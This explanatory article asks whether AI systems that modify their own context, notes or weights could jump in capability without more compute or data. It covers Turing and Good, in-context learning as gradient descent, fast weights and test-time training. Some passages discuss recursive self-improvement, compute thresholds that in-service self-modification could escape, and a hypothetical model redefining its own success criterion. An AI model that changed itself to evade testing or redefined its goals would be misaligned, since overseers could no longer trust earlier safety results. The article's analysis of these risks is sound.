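# Could AI systems that modify their own internal state produce capability jumps without more compute or data?

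## What the question asks

Self-modification is a change an AI system makes to the text it is working from, the notes it keeps, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, or the program code around it. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. It has become practical with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models can write code and their own workings are files that code can alter. In November 2026, for example, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues) reported that a language model had raised its score on maths problems by editing itself, without a training run.

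Some writers expect AI systems that modify their own internal state to gain abilities suddenly, on the same hardware and with no new data. Others think such changes only bring out abilities that earlier training had already produced, or that the gains come from extra compute or data that wasn't counted. Judging between these views requires a rough understanding of how a model acquires its abilities.

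### How a model learns, and when it stops

A language model is a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the stored numbers it multiplies by, and a mid-sized model has tens of billions of them. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output, gives a probability for each possible next token.

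Before training the weights are random and the predictions worthless. The training program takes a stretch of text, does a forward pass, and measures how badly the network predicted the token that actually followed. This measure is the loss, L. A second computation then works backwards through the network and finds, for each weight w, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

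new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developer sets. The program repeats this step over trillions of tokens. Together, the steps produce a network that can use French and do arithmetic, though no single step contains anything recognisable as either.

After this long first phase, developers usually adjust the weights further by training on smaller sets of examples or by rewarding answers that people or programs judge to be good (reinforcement learning). Once a leading model is released, its weights stay frozen, as the AI news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*. A user who praises an answer in a chat does not change them.

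A deployed model still has its context, the text and intermediate results it holds while it answers. The context contains the user's question, any accompanying documents, and the answer so far, since the model produces one token per forward pass and each token is added to the input for the next pass. The context disappears when the session ends unless something saves it. A chatbot that seems to remember a user from last month is reading notes from a separate database. Transformer compares such a chatbot to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

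In this question, data means anything from outside the system that it can learn from, such as text, worked examples, corrections and answer keys. Compute means the amount of arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token. Training takes about six, because the backward pass requires roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass.

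A model with ten billion weights, trained on ten trillion tokens, therefore takes about 6 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The same model can answer a question in a thousand tokens using 2 × 10^13 FLOP, which is thirty billion times less. That gap largely explains why people think of training as creating a model's abilities and everything afterwards as merely using them.

### Three claims

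The question in the title packs together three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. A system can change itself for the better.
2. It can do so with compute and data fixed.
3. The gain can be a jump, meaning a gain much larger than the previous trend would have produced in the same time, on a measure fixed beforehand.

Suppose a school district uses a model with ten billion weights to draw up timetables. The model solves 40 of 100 test problems that are never used to improve it. Over the past year, staff have raised its score by about four points a month by adjusting its instructions.

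Now the district lets the model rewrite its own notes for three months, using the staff's corrections, and its score ends at 52. The model has improved by changing itself, so claim 1 holds. But one of its new notes is an instruction to draft five timetables and keep the best, so every answer takes five times as much compute. Most of the other new notes restate what the staff told it, which is added data. Claim 2 therefore fails. Claim 3 also fails, because the staff were already raising the score by twelve points in three months without any self-modification.

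Next the district gives the model access to its weights. The model finds that some of its lost answers end in a phrase repeated endlessly, and it writes a few lines of code that weaken the weights responsible. After two weeks of this, the score is 54. Answers take no more compute than before, and nobody supplied a correction. The model ran ten thousand test drafts to check its edit, which used 2 × 10^17 FLOP, or one three-millionth of its training compute. Claim 2 therefore holds, or nearly so. Claim 1 probably holds too, but a gain of two problems in a hundred could easily be luck, and it is not a jump.

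In another episode, the model drafts two hundred million timetables over a weekend, keeps the ones that a checking program accepts, and trains itself on those. Its score rises to 85. This is clearly a jump, and the system clearly brought it about. But the drafting alone takes 4 × 10^21 FLOP, twenty thousand times as much as the tests of the weight edit, so claim 2 fails badly.

The title question is about a case in which all three claims hold at once, as they would if the fortnight's edit had raised the score to 85. Most of the evidence offered for such a case supports only one or two of the claims, but it can still be important. What happened over the weekend in the example would worry a safety engineer regardless of how much compute it used.

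### Where the idea comes from

Alan Turing described a self-modifying machine in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, reprinted in Jack Copeland's *The Essential Turing* (2004). The lecture was about the Automatic Computing Engine, an electronic computer he was designing at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He asked his listeners to imagine that its programs, which he called instruction tables, could occasionally modify themselves. After some time the instructions might have changed beyond recognition, but the machine might still be producing the results its makers had first wanted, only much more efficiently. Turing compared the machine to a pupil who had learnt a good deal from his master and added much more by his own work, and he thought one would have to call this intelligence. He was describing claim 1 and something close to claim 2, since the machine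 stays the same and only its instructions change.

Turing then took back much of this. He said we want a machine that can learn from experience, and that letting it alter its own instructions provides the mechanism, "but this of course does not get us very far". He did not explain why, but his next remarks suggest a reason. Human mathematicians have always had long training, which he likened to putting instruction tables into a machine. Since no person adds much to the body of knowledge, he argued, we should not expect a machine to build up very many tables by itself. It would need contact with people to adapt to their standards. He suggested starting with chess because the opponent's moves provide that contact automatically. He also said the experiment depended on hardware, and guessed that real progress might take a few million binary digits of memory.

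In present-day terms, a system may be able to rewrite itself but have no good information about what to write. That information has to come from somewhere, so data and compute still matter. Fan and colleagues quote Turing's remark at the start of their paper but stop just before his reservation, which is the more useful half.

The second source is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician Irving John Good. It imagines a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, and so could design better machines still. Good did not assume fixed hardware. He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and its successors could be any size. A recent version of the idea, *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, also does not assume fixed hardware.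 It describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor, and expects the present trend to lead there only "given enough compute".

The title's question is Turing's, about one machine whose instructions change while its hardware stays fixed. Many of the people who worry about it have Good's conclusion in mind. The two are easy to confuse, but Good's conclusion doesn't assume fixed hardware.

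### Why the answer matters

The question arises from a worry about catastrophic harm. California's law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) covers large risks that are foreseeable and material. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them: a model that could contribute to death or serious injury for fifty or more people or to a billion dollars of damage, give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, or escape the control of its developer or user. Much of the protection against such risks depends on the assumption that a model's abilities change slowly, or only when somebody runs a large training job.

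Safety testers examine one particular set of weights, with particular tools and instructions around it. Because the weights stay frozen afterwards, the result applies to every copy in use. If a system changes its weights in service, the result describes an earlier version. Freezing the weights also protects a model from manipulation. As Transformer points out, bad actors could easily teach racism to a model that updated itself on every piece of user feedback.

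Legal rules rely on the assumption in a different way, by setting compute thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The timetabling model, at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, would fall well below that. The Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives the Act's explanation of the threshold, says the count covers work meant to enhance a model "prior to deployment". On that wording, improvements that a system makes to itself in service are not counted. Companies that modify someone else's model take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. For the timetabling model, a third is 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a million times the compute used in the tests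 of its weight edit.

California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts more kinds of compute toward it. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, as the law firm Orrick notes in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). This broader count would hardly help here, because testing the invented edit would add two billionths of the threshold, even if the edit had taken the score to 85. A compute total measures only the compute used, and claims 2 and 3 together imply that a change's effect on capability can be out of proportion to that amount.

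The European rules account for some of this. The recital treats training compute as only one of the relevant approximations for capability. Article 51 lets the Commission adjust the compute threshold as algorithms improve, and classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, regardless of compute. But somebody has to notice those capabilities first, so this kind of classification still depends on testing.

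Forecasters assume that change is steady, though not necessarily slow. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI models can reliably complete, measured by the time a person would need, has been doubling about every four months. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed software tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of twelve hours. The company projects that systems could handle tasks of several weeks in 2027. Planners can work with a steady trend, even a steep one. A jump in the sense of claim 3 would break that trend without the months of visible construction and spending that usually come before a big training run.

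The steepness also makes a jump harder to demonstrate. By this measure, the trend over one year was an eightfold gain, from an hour and a half to twelve hours. A self-modifying system that improved that much over the same period would only have matched the trend.

A reader can test a claim of this kind with six checks. The order matters because when a claim fails an early check, there is often nothing left to examine in the later ones.

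1. What changed? Find out whether the system altered its context, its saved notes, its weights, the code around it or its learning rule, and whether the change outlasts the session.
2. What did it cost? Count the compute that went into finding and testing the change, any extra compute on each answer afterwards, and every grade, correction or answer key that came from outside.
3. Is the gain real? Look for problems that played no part in making or choosing the change, for a difference too large to be luck, and for the trend that the gain would have to beat.
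4. Is the ability new? The model may have had it all along and shown it unreliably.
5. Does the gain help to produce the next one? A single improvement, even a large one, is a different thing from a process that feeds itself.
6. What does someone now have to test again? Any earlier safety result belongs to the system as it was before the change.

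## Identify what changes: the context or the weights

A deployed AI system has at least five parts that could change: its context, its saved notes, its weights, its scaffold and its learning rule. The scaffold is the prompts, tools and code around a model that turn it into an agent. The learning rule is the procedure that determines how experience alters the other parts. People call a change to any of these parts self-improvement, but the parts differ in how long a change lasts, how much they can hold and how much compute a change adds to each later answer.

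| Part | How long a change lasts | How much it can hold | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Until the session ends | One context window, up to one or two million tokens | The model processes the whole context, and each new token takes more work as the context grows |
| Saved notes | Until an edit or deletion | Almost unlimited on disk, but only notes loaded into the context affect an answer | Searching the notes and processing whatever the search loads |
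| Weights | Until the next weight update | Limited by the number of weights, which already hold everything the model learned before | Little or none |
| Scaffold | Until an edit to the code | Any program or tool the machine can run | Anything from a saving to thousands of extra model runs |
| Learning rule | Until an edit to the rule | No facts or skills, only a way of acquiring them | None, though later updates may become cheaper or dearer |

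A context window of two million tokens holds about 25 novels, according to Transformer, but a model does not use all of it equally well. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) cites several studies in which performance levelled off or declined as more material was added to the context.

Saved notes outlast the session. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how a model writes facts, experience and intermediate results to storage and retrieves them later, so the knowledge it can reach grows while its weights stay the same. But notes can lose information when space runs short, because an agent usually summarises its older text, a step called compaction. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that Zahn and Chana found compaction lost 60% of the facts and, without warning, some instructions about how to behave.

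Knowledge stored in the weights needs no lookup, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists speed and compactness among the advantages of storing it there. The same review notes that it is hard to update one piece of that knowledge without changing the rest. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that a weight matrix has no way to delete a fact comparable to deleting a row from a database, and no record of where a change came from.

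New learning also competes with old learning for space. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) observes that fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new material, writes into the bits that already hold the model and adds no new space. If this destroys earlier abilities, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore describes weights as well suited to knowledge that is stable, well checked and frequently used, and leaves immediate adaptation to the context.

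An investigator can often find out which part changed by removing parts of the system. If the timetabling model's gain disappears in a fresh session, it was in the context. If it survives a fresh session but disappears when the investigator deletes the notes, it was in the notes. If it survives both, the investigator can put the old weights back into the new scaffold and run the test problems again. These are basic checks that take little effort, and a report of self-improvement should include them.

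### How deep the change goes

Changes stored in the same place can differ in kind. A saved note might contain a room number, a way of working or a new standard for a good timetable. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) sorts changes by their target rather than their location. At the shallowest level, a system acts without changing its organisation. At deeper levels, it can change a low-level rule, a control rule that governs other rules (including the mechanism that updates them), or the criterion it uses to judge whether a change was worth keeping.

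The timetabling model could do all of these by writing notes. "Never put chemistry in room 12" is a low-level rule. "Draft five timetables and keep the best" is a control rule, since it governs how the model makes any timetable. A note that redefines "best" to give short days for teachers more weight than short days for pupils changes the criterion. After that change, the model's results might improve steadily by its own measure even if the timetables were no better for the school district.

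Koch knows of no uncontroversial example of an existing artificial system that revises its own criterion. In reinforcement learning, developers generally set the reward. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own improvement code, uses selection criteria that people specified. This matters for the title question because a fixed outside criterion gives the system information about what scores well.

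Whether a change counts as *self*-modification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If a separate program trains a model, the model has not modified itself. But if the system includes the model, the training program and whatever starts the training, the same event is self-modification. Koch accepts either boundary as long as the writer states it and keeps to it. The wider boundary also includes the training program's compute, so it is unfair to credit the larger system with the gain while counting only the smaller system's compute.

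Koch also proposes a transfer test. If a system has changed only a low-level rule, it should do better at the task while learning new tasks much as it did before. If it has changed how it learns, its learning should look different across several tasks. The district could give its improved model a new job, such as planning bus routes, and compare its rate of improvement with the old version's, since the starting score alone would not show which kind of change had occurred. Claims of runaway improvement usually require a change in how the system learns, because a better way of learning is the most direct reason to expect the next gain to come more easily.

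### How learning in context resembles training

An ordinary language model does not change its weights while it answers, but it often gets better at an unfamiliar task when a user gives it a few examples. This is called in-context learning. One explanation is that the forward pass carries out something like a step of training, and in a very simple case this correspondence is mathematically exact.

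The task is linear regression. There are N examples, each with an input x_i, which is a list of numbers, and a target y_i, which is a single number. A linear model with weights w predicts w·x, meaning that it multiplies each input number by the matching weight and adds up the results. The loss is half the average squared error:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (y_i − w·x_i)²

Its gradient is −(1/N) Σ (y_i − w·x_i) x_i. If all the weights start at zero, the prediction w·x_i is zero and the gradient reduces to −(1/N) Σ y_i x_i. One training step moves the weights against the gradient, at learning rate η:

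w₁ = (η/N) Σ y_i x_i

For a new input x_q, the model after that one step predicts

w₁·x_q = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i·x_q)

The prediction is a sum over the examples. Each example contributes its target, weighted by how well its input matches the new one.

Attention, the part of a language model that draws on earlier tokens, does much the same thing. It computes a key, a value and a query from each token, each of them a list of numbers. To process the current token, it compares that token's query q with every earlier key k_i and adds up the earlier values v_i, weighted by how well their keys match. In a simplified form called linear attention, the output is Σ v_i (k_i·q). This is the formula above if the keys are the example inputs, the values are the targets times η/N, and the query is the new input.

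Suppose there are two examples, x = (1, 0) with y = 2 and x = (0, 1) with y = 3, and η/N = 1. For the query (1, 1), the first match is 1×1 + 0×1 = 1 and the second is also 1, so attention gives 2×1 + 3×1 = 5. One training step from zero produces the weights 2×(1, 0) + 3×(0, 1) = (2, 3), which also give (2, 3)·(1, 1) = 5, but the attention layer never stores those weights.

This case is convenient because its two inputs do not overlap. If the second example were instead x = (1, 1) and y = 5, which fits the same underlying weights of 2 and 3, the query (1, 1) would get 2×1 + 5×2 = 12, even though the context contains the right answer, 5. One step can overshoot when examples share features. Ordinary training deals with this by taking many smaller steps.

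*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald and colleagues, 2022) set out this correspondence and tested it by training a single linear attention layer on regression problems. The layer's performance matched one step of gradient descent, even on inputs unlike those in its training. Akyürek and colleagues developed a similar account of linear models at about the same time. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that such a layer performs one step of gradient descent if it minimises the training loss on this kind of data.

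It is much less clear that language models work this way. Many use non-linear attention, and people use them for tasks other than linear regression. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi questioned in 2024 whether pretrained language models learn by gradient descent in context at all, and Chlon and Huang say existing accounts describe stylised models.

Min and colleagues found that examples with random labels still help language models. This conflicts with the formula, in which the targets y_i carry the information about what to predict, so scrambling them should ruin the answer. Chlon and Huang's explanation is that such examples still show the format, the subject and the range of possible answers. Some in-context learning therefore probably consists of recognising which familiar task the user has in mind.

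Even where the gradient account is right, a layer can perform the step only because earlier training gave it suitable keys, values and queries. The examples in the context are also new data. In-context learning shows that a system can improve at a task with its weights fixed, but it relies on both compute and data, which the title question holds constant.

### Why context does not become a weight change

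A more general result needs no assumption about linear attention. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that the effect of a context on a layer is mathematically the same as a change to that layer's weights. The attention part of a layer passes a list of numbers on to an ordinary network, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Call the list a when the context is absent. The context shifts it to a + Δa. Then

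W(a + Δa) = (W + (WΔa)aᵀ/‖a‖²) a

The left side is the actual computation, with the original weights and the context in place. The right side has no context but an altered weight matrix. Multiplying out the right side shows that the two are equal. The added term gives (WΔa)(aᵀa)/‖a‖², which equals WΔa because aᵀa is the squared length ‖a‖². The added matrix is the product of one column and one row, which makes it a simple kind of matrix, called rank one.

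Dherin and colleagues checked an extended version of the identity on a ten-layer network they had trained on linear regression, and the outputs agreed to within about a millionth. But the computer never carries out the calculation on the right, and the altered matrix applies to only one token, because its formula contains that token's own a. The agreement therefore doesn't show that a model rewrites its weights whenever someone gives it a prompt.

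Suppose W doubles every number, and the context shifts one token from a = (1, 0) to (1, 1). The layer's output is then (2, 2). The equivalent altered matrix has the rows (2, 0) and (2, 2), and it turns (1, 0) into (2, 2). If the context also shifts a second token from a = (0, 1) to (1, 1), its output should be (2, 2) as well. But the altered matrix turns (0, 1) into (0, 2), which is what the original weights would give without the context, so the first token's alteration doesn't reproduce the context's effect on the second. A real model would need a different alteration for every token, and all of them depend on a context that disappears when the session ends.

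Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the identity also holds for random, untrained weights and for any prompt. It describes how context acts on a layer, not whether the model learns anything good from it. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to other token positions, finds the same rank-one form, and leaves models trained on language to future work. Using a different method, Chlon and Huang also write a transformer's stored context as a change to its weights, but with step sizes that depend on the query.

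One could still look for a single fixed weight change that roughly reproduces a context's effect on every token. Dherin and colleagues computed the exact changes for up to a hundred sample queries and fitted a single change to them all. On a one-layer network doing linear regression, this change came close to matching the effect of the full context, even for new queries.

The approach worked less well in a language model. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) tested a fixed rank-one change based on this work in a model with half a billion weights. They used six small tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into French. The change averaged 13%, compared with 89% when the examples were in the context. It scored 59% on capitals and 0% on translation and arithmetic. They tuned only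 which layer to change and by how much, so a more careful version might do better.

If a developer says that a model "updates its weights as it reads", one should ask whether the weights are different afterwards. Some newer designs do change their weights during use. An ordinary model does not, so the next user gets the same weights as the last.

### The dispute over notes

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum essay from early 2026, argues that a model may not need lasting weight changes if it can write things down before its context disappears. At the end of each task, the model writes a few short memories that it should always have in view, plus longer documentation that it can look up. According to the essay, these notes could provide most of what people want from continual learning, which is learning that happens during use and lasts without destroying what the model learned before.

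The essay gives a rough estimate of how long a model's memories would take to fill its context window. It assumes a window of a million tokens with half reserved for the current task, which leaves 500,000 for memories. If each task produces 1,000 tokens of memories and the model does ten tasks a day, it fills the space in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a new model that inherits the notes, compresses them and perhaps has a larger window. The author admits to making up these numbers and thinks they are pessimistic. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

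The estimate covers storage but not the compute needed to run the model. By the rule of thumb of two operations per weight per token, a model with ten billion weights needs 10^16 FLOP to read 500,000 tokens of notes. Writing a thousand-token answer takes 2 × 10^13 FLOP, so reading the notes takes five hundred times as much compute as answering. An operator can avoid most of the repeated computation by keeping the intermediate results in memory, in a key-value cache, though the model must still use the cache for each new token. Training on the same notes once would take about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, as much as reading them three times. On compute alone, weights soon look like the better place for anything the model needs every day, but getting the notes into the weights properly is difficult.

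A commenter on the essay objected that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context but can't learn to play like the best humans that way, and saw no sign that bigger models soon would. The essay's author replied that Claude can already play a newly invented game in a limited way after reading the rules, and that notes on its mistakes would help it play better in the next session. The commenter thought a large enough temporary memory could in principle hold any skill, but that nobody has a method for filling it with deep new skills rather than things to look up.

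Prominent people in the field are similarly divided. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that the problem is easier than it seems. The researcher Nathan Lambert expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a separate solution to continual learning.

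A formula from Chlon and Huang helps to separate what the two camps are talking about. They measure the benefit of new data in bits. If the data raise the probability that a model gives to the right answer from 1/8 to 1/2, the model gains two bits. Whether the data sit in the context or in the weights, the average gain is

gain = information stored about the question + prior repair − decoding loss

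Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, such as what form the answers take. Even uninformative examples can provide it. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best possible prediction from what it has stored. So apart from prior repair, neither the context nor the weights can yield more than the data contain. If all the data fit in the context window, fine-tuning on them can outperform putting them in context only by reducing decoding loss.

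In these terms, the argument for notes is about storage, while the chess objection is about decoding. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a model with the rules in its context has all the information it needs. It plays badly because working out the move is too hard for it. Longer notes about the rules won't help, but practice might. Practice takes compute, though, which suggests that a deep skill acquired through weight updates will usually fail the condition of "without more compute or data", even when no new data come in.

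### What happens on the same task

Skianis and Likas gave the same small model the same sixteen examples, either in its context or through one of four fine-tuning methods. The model averaged 89.3% across six tasks with the examples in its context, and a slightly lower 86.5% to 88.2% after fine-tuning. When they reworded the questions, the model with examples in its context still scored 89%, but one fine-tuned version fell to 48% because fine-tuning had partly tied the skill to the original wording.

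Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a similar narrowness in large models. They constructed datasets whose contents could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data, and presented the material either in the context or through fine-tuning. Learning from context generalised better in some cases. Adding a model's in-context inferences to the fine-tuning data improved the results of fine-tuning, but a model must first run to produce those inferences, which takes compute.

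How a system writes to its weights can matter more than whether it does. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, trained models directly on sentences stating facts. The models then recalled 30% of the facts in a chat, compared with 80% when the facts were in the context. Their scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, also fell by 36 to 38 percentage points.

Saka's other method trained the model on its own behaviour. The model first sorted new inputs with a conclusion written in its prompt, and training then taught it to sort them the same way without the prompt. Two models trained this way scored 0.83 and 0.88, against 0.84 and 0.88 with the conclusion in context, and they did no worse at mathematics. This is a single-author preprint, but the pattern makes sense. The training moved an ability from the context into the weights, which reduced how much the model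 had to read but did not improve the ability beyond what the context already gave.

In all these tests, a model has to absorb something it is given. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, studied agents that learn from their own attempts. They tested a nine-billion-weight model on 109 tasks in four settings: repairing a code library, organising files through apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and fixing database queries. The agent made sixteen attempts at each task before learning from it, and only those attempts counted towards its score. A grader marked every attempt, so the agent also had outside information to learn from.

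With no learning between tasks, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning on its weights, which favoured what set better attempts apart from worse ones, raised this to 37.0%. Keeping records of successful attempts in the context raised it to 49.4%, and doing both raised it to 51.6%. The weight updates went into a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights on top of a frozen model. Updating the adapter by having the model learn from its own predictions after seeing feedback gave a slightly lower average than no learning.

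Context clearly worked better than weight updates here, but it had a side effect. Agents that could see past attempts stopped looking up things they already knew, which saved time, but they also stopped checking their work. On the last database task of one run, the unadapted model tested a query before submitting in all sixteen of its attempts, while the model with past experience did so in none of its sixteen. All thirty-two attempts failed. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking. The database setting was also the only one where weight updates alone did as well as context, at 33.1% against 32.7%. It had 44 tasks, about twice as many as the other settings, which may have given weight updates, the slower method, time to catch up.

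Weight updates do better in some other comparisons. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite work by Fallah and colleagues in which they beat in-context learning on an adversarial instruction-following task. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on a model with eight billion weights and finds that the best one depends on how the world changes. In one experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. A method called GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions, gained almost 40% on finance but lost nearly all of that gain when the biology stage began, so written instructions can evidently suffer from forgetting too. Only one method, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the model close to its own earlier behaviour, finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

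The same fine-tuning method did badly on the task of learning facts that had changed on Wikipedia. Its score on facts that had *not* changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the new facts best, though its score on the unchanged ones also dropped, from 0.32 to 0.26. So the fine-tuning method, which kept skills best across subjects, was poor at correcting individual facts. A system that has to do both may need to change in more than one place. *Continual Learning in Transition* describes one such system, SKILL0, which first collects skills outside the model and then trains them into the weights.

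None of this settles whether notes would be enough for months of real work. At the essay's rate of ten tasks a day, the longest run in Mirtaheri and colleagues' main experiment would cover less than a week of work. After searching roughly two hundred benchmarks and methods, *Continual-ARC* (2026) concludes that the comparison between memory and weights exists "only in pieces", and that nobody has yet made it on recurring tasks.

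## Check how a model updates its weights while it runs

An ordinary language model's weights stay the same while it answers, but since the early 1990s researchers have been building networks whose weights change as they run. A company that uses one can truthfully say its model learns while it runs. How much that means depends on who chose the update rule (the formula that turns experience into a weight change) and where the learning signal comes from (the signal that indicates which changes are improvements). If people fixed the rule and users supply the signal, the system has modified itself only in a weak sense.

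### Fast weights

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed splitting a network in two. A slow network, trained in the usual way, reads the input and at each step writes changes into the weights of a second, fast network. The slow weights stay fixed after training. The fast weights change with every input and act as a short-term memory. Others had already described connections that change quickly, and in 1987 Hinton and Plaut gave a network two sets of weights that learned at different speeds. But Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, say that no network before 1991 had learned by gradient descent to compute such changes itself. (Schmidhuber is judging his own priority here.)

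The slow network writes to the memory by producing a key and a value and adding their product to the fast weights. Schlag and colleagues showed that linear attention is the same design apart from a normalising step. They then used the older idea of fast weights to find faults in linear attention.

Suppose the timetabling model stores chemistry's room number, 2, under a key for chemistry, and chemistry later moves to room 5. A memory that can only add would then return 2 + 5 = 7, which is neither room. Schlag and colleagues' version first looks up the value stored under that key, then adds only the difference, 5 − 2 = 3, so the memory returns 5. This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The network also computes a write strength between 0 and 1 for each new entry, so it can learn how much the new value should replace the old one.

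This kind of memory also fills up. If each key has 64 numbers, at most 64 keys can avoid overlapping. In the tests, an additive memory began to make errors at about 60 entries.

The choice between the two rules, both designed by people, made a clear difference on real text. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On Wikipedia articles, a network with 90 million weights had a perplexity of 33.0 with the additive rule and 31.5 with the delta rule, while a standard transformer had 29.6. When the researchers did not clear the memory, perplexity rose above 260 with the additive rule and fell to 29.4 with the delta rule.

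Schmidhuber also proposed a network that changes all of its weights, including the ones that determine the changes. Irie, Schlag and colleagues built a practical version in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022). At each step, the matrix turns an input into an output, plus a key, a query and a learning rate that it uses to update itself by the delta rule. The updated matrix produces the next key, query and learning rate, so each change affects how the matrix changes next. Training sets only this layer's starting matrix, according to *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), so that matrix has to contain the whole procedure for self-modification.

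This design comes about as close as any here to a network choosing its own update rule, but Irie and colleagues chose the delta rule and used ordinary training to find the starting matrix. They tested the design on learning from a few labelled examples and on playing computer-generated games, and called its performance competitive. They also say that such networks can in principle learn to learn, and learn to learn to learn, "in the sense of recursive self-improvement", but competitive scores on small tasks are not evidence that this happens.

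### Layers that train on what they read

A newer family of designs puts a small neural network inside a layer of a larger one and trains the small network on the text as it arrives. This is called test-time training. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, use the same kind of step as ordinary training:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t)

Here x_t is the current token as a list of numbers, W_t is the small network's weights after processing it, η is the learning rate and ∇ℓ is the gradient of a loss. The loss needs no labels, because the layer makes two altered versions of the token and the small network predicts one from the other. The network's weights take one gradient step to reduce the prediction error, and the updated network then computes the layer's output.

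Before release, developers train the whole network to predict text. This outer loop determines how the layer alters each token, the small network's starting weights, and the size of its update steps. During use, only the inner loop runs, and it changes only the small network. The researchers chose gradient descent as the learning rule, earlier training determined what was worth learning, and the signal comes from the user's text.

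Sun and colleagues found that frequent updates improved a model with 125 million weights. When they computed every change from the starting weights, which amounts to one big step, the perplexity was 14.05. Refreshing the weights after every 16 tokens cut it to 12.35, the largest gain from any single part of the design.

Sun and colleagues then compared their layers with a transformer and with Mamba, a recurrent model that compresses what it has read into a memory of fixed size. The largest models had about 1.3 billion weights. With 2,000 tokens of context, the simpler of the two new layers did about as well as the transformer and Mamba. With 8,000, it did better than Mamba. In longer texts, its predictions kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, as the transformer's did, while Mamba's stopped improving after 16,000. The new layers do a constant amount of work per token, whereas a transformer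 does more as the text gets longer. But the more powerful layer ran slowly because the hardware spent so much time moving data in and out of memory, and the researchers leave open whether its benefits justify the slowdown.

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) added two things to the update in *Titans*. They call the gradient "surprise" because it is large when the memory predicted a token badly. The first addition carries part of the earlier surprise forward, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising event. The second is a forgetting gate, which shrinks the old weights by a fraction that the network computes from the input. Removing the forgetting gate raised perplexity from 27.0 to 29.0, a larger increase than from removing any other component they tested.

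The largest Titans models had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens, which is small by current standards. The best versions averaged 52.5% on eight tests, mostly of common sense, compared with 48.6% for a transformer and 51.4% for the best rival. The gap was much wider when the models had to find one piece of information in 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. On the hardest version of this task, the best Titans model scored 95.2%, while test-time training layers and two recurrent designs scored 0%.

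These margins may be unreliable. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original Titans paper came without code and left several design choices unclear, which made its results hard to reproduce. One of the averages also looks wrong. The results table lists 47.3% for test-time training layers at the largest model size, but the eight scores in that row average 49.4%. Using 49.4% roughly halves the gap between these layers and the Titans memory module used on its own, which averages 51.5%.

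*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) uses a standard transformer, with no special layer, that can attend only to recent text. The model keeps training itself to predict the next token as it reads, so its weights store information from text it can no longer attend to. Earlier training finds starting weights that learn well from these updates. With three billion weights, the model used longer texts as effectively as a transformer that could attend to everything, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. The saving in compute is useful, but the model only matched what an existing design could already do.

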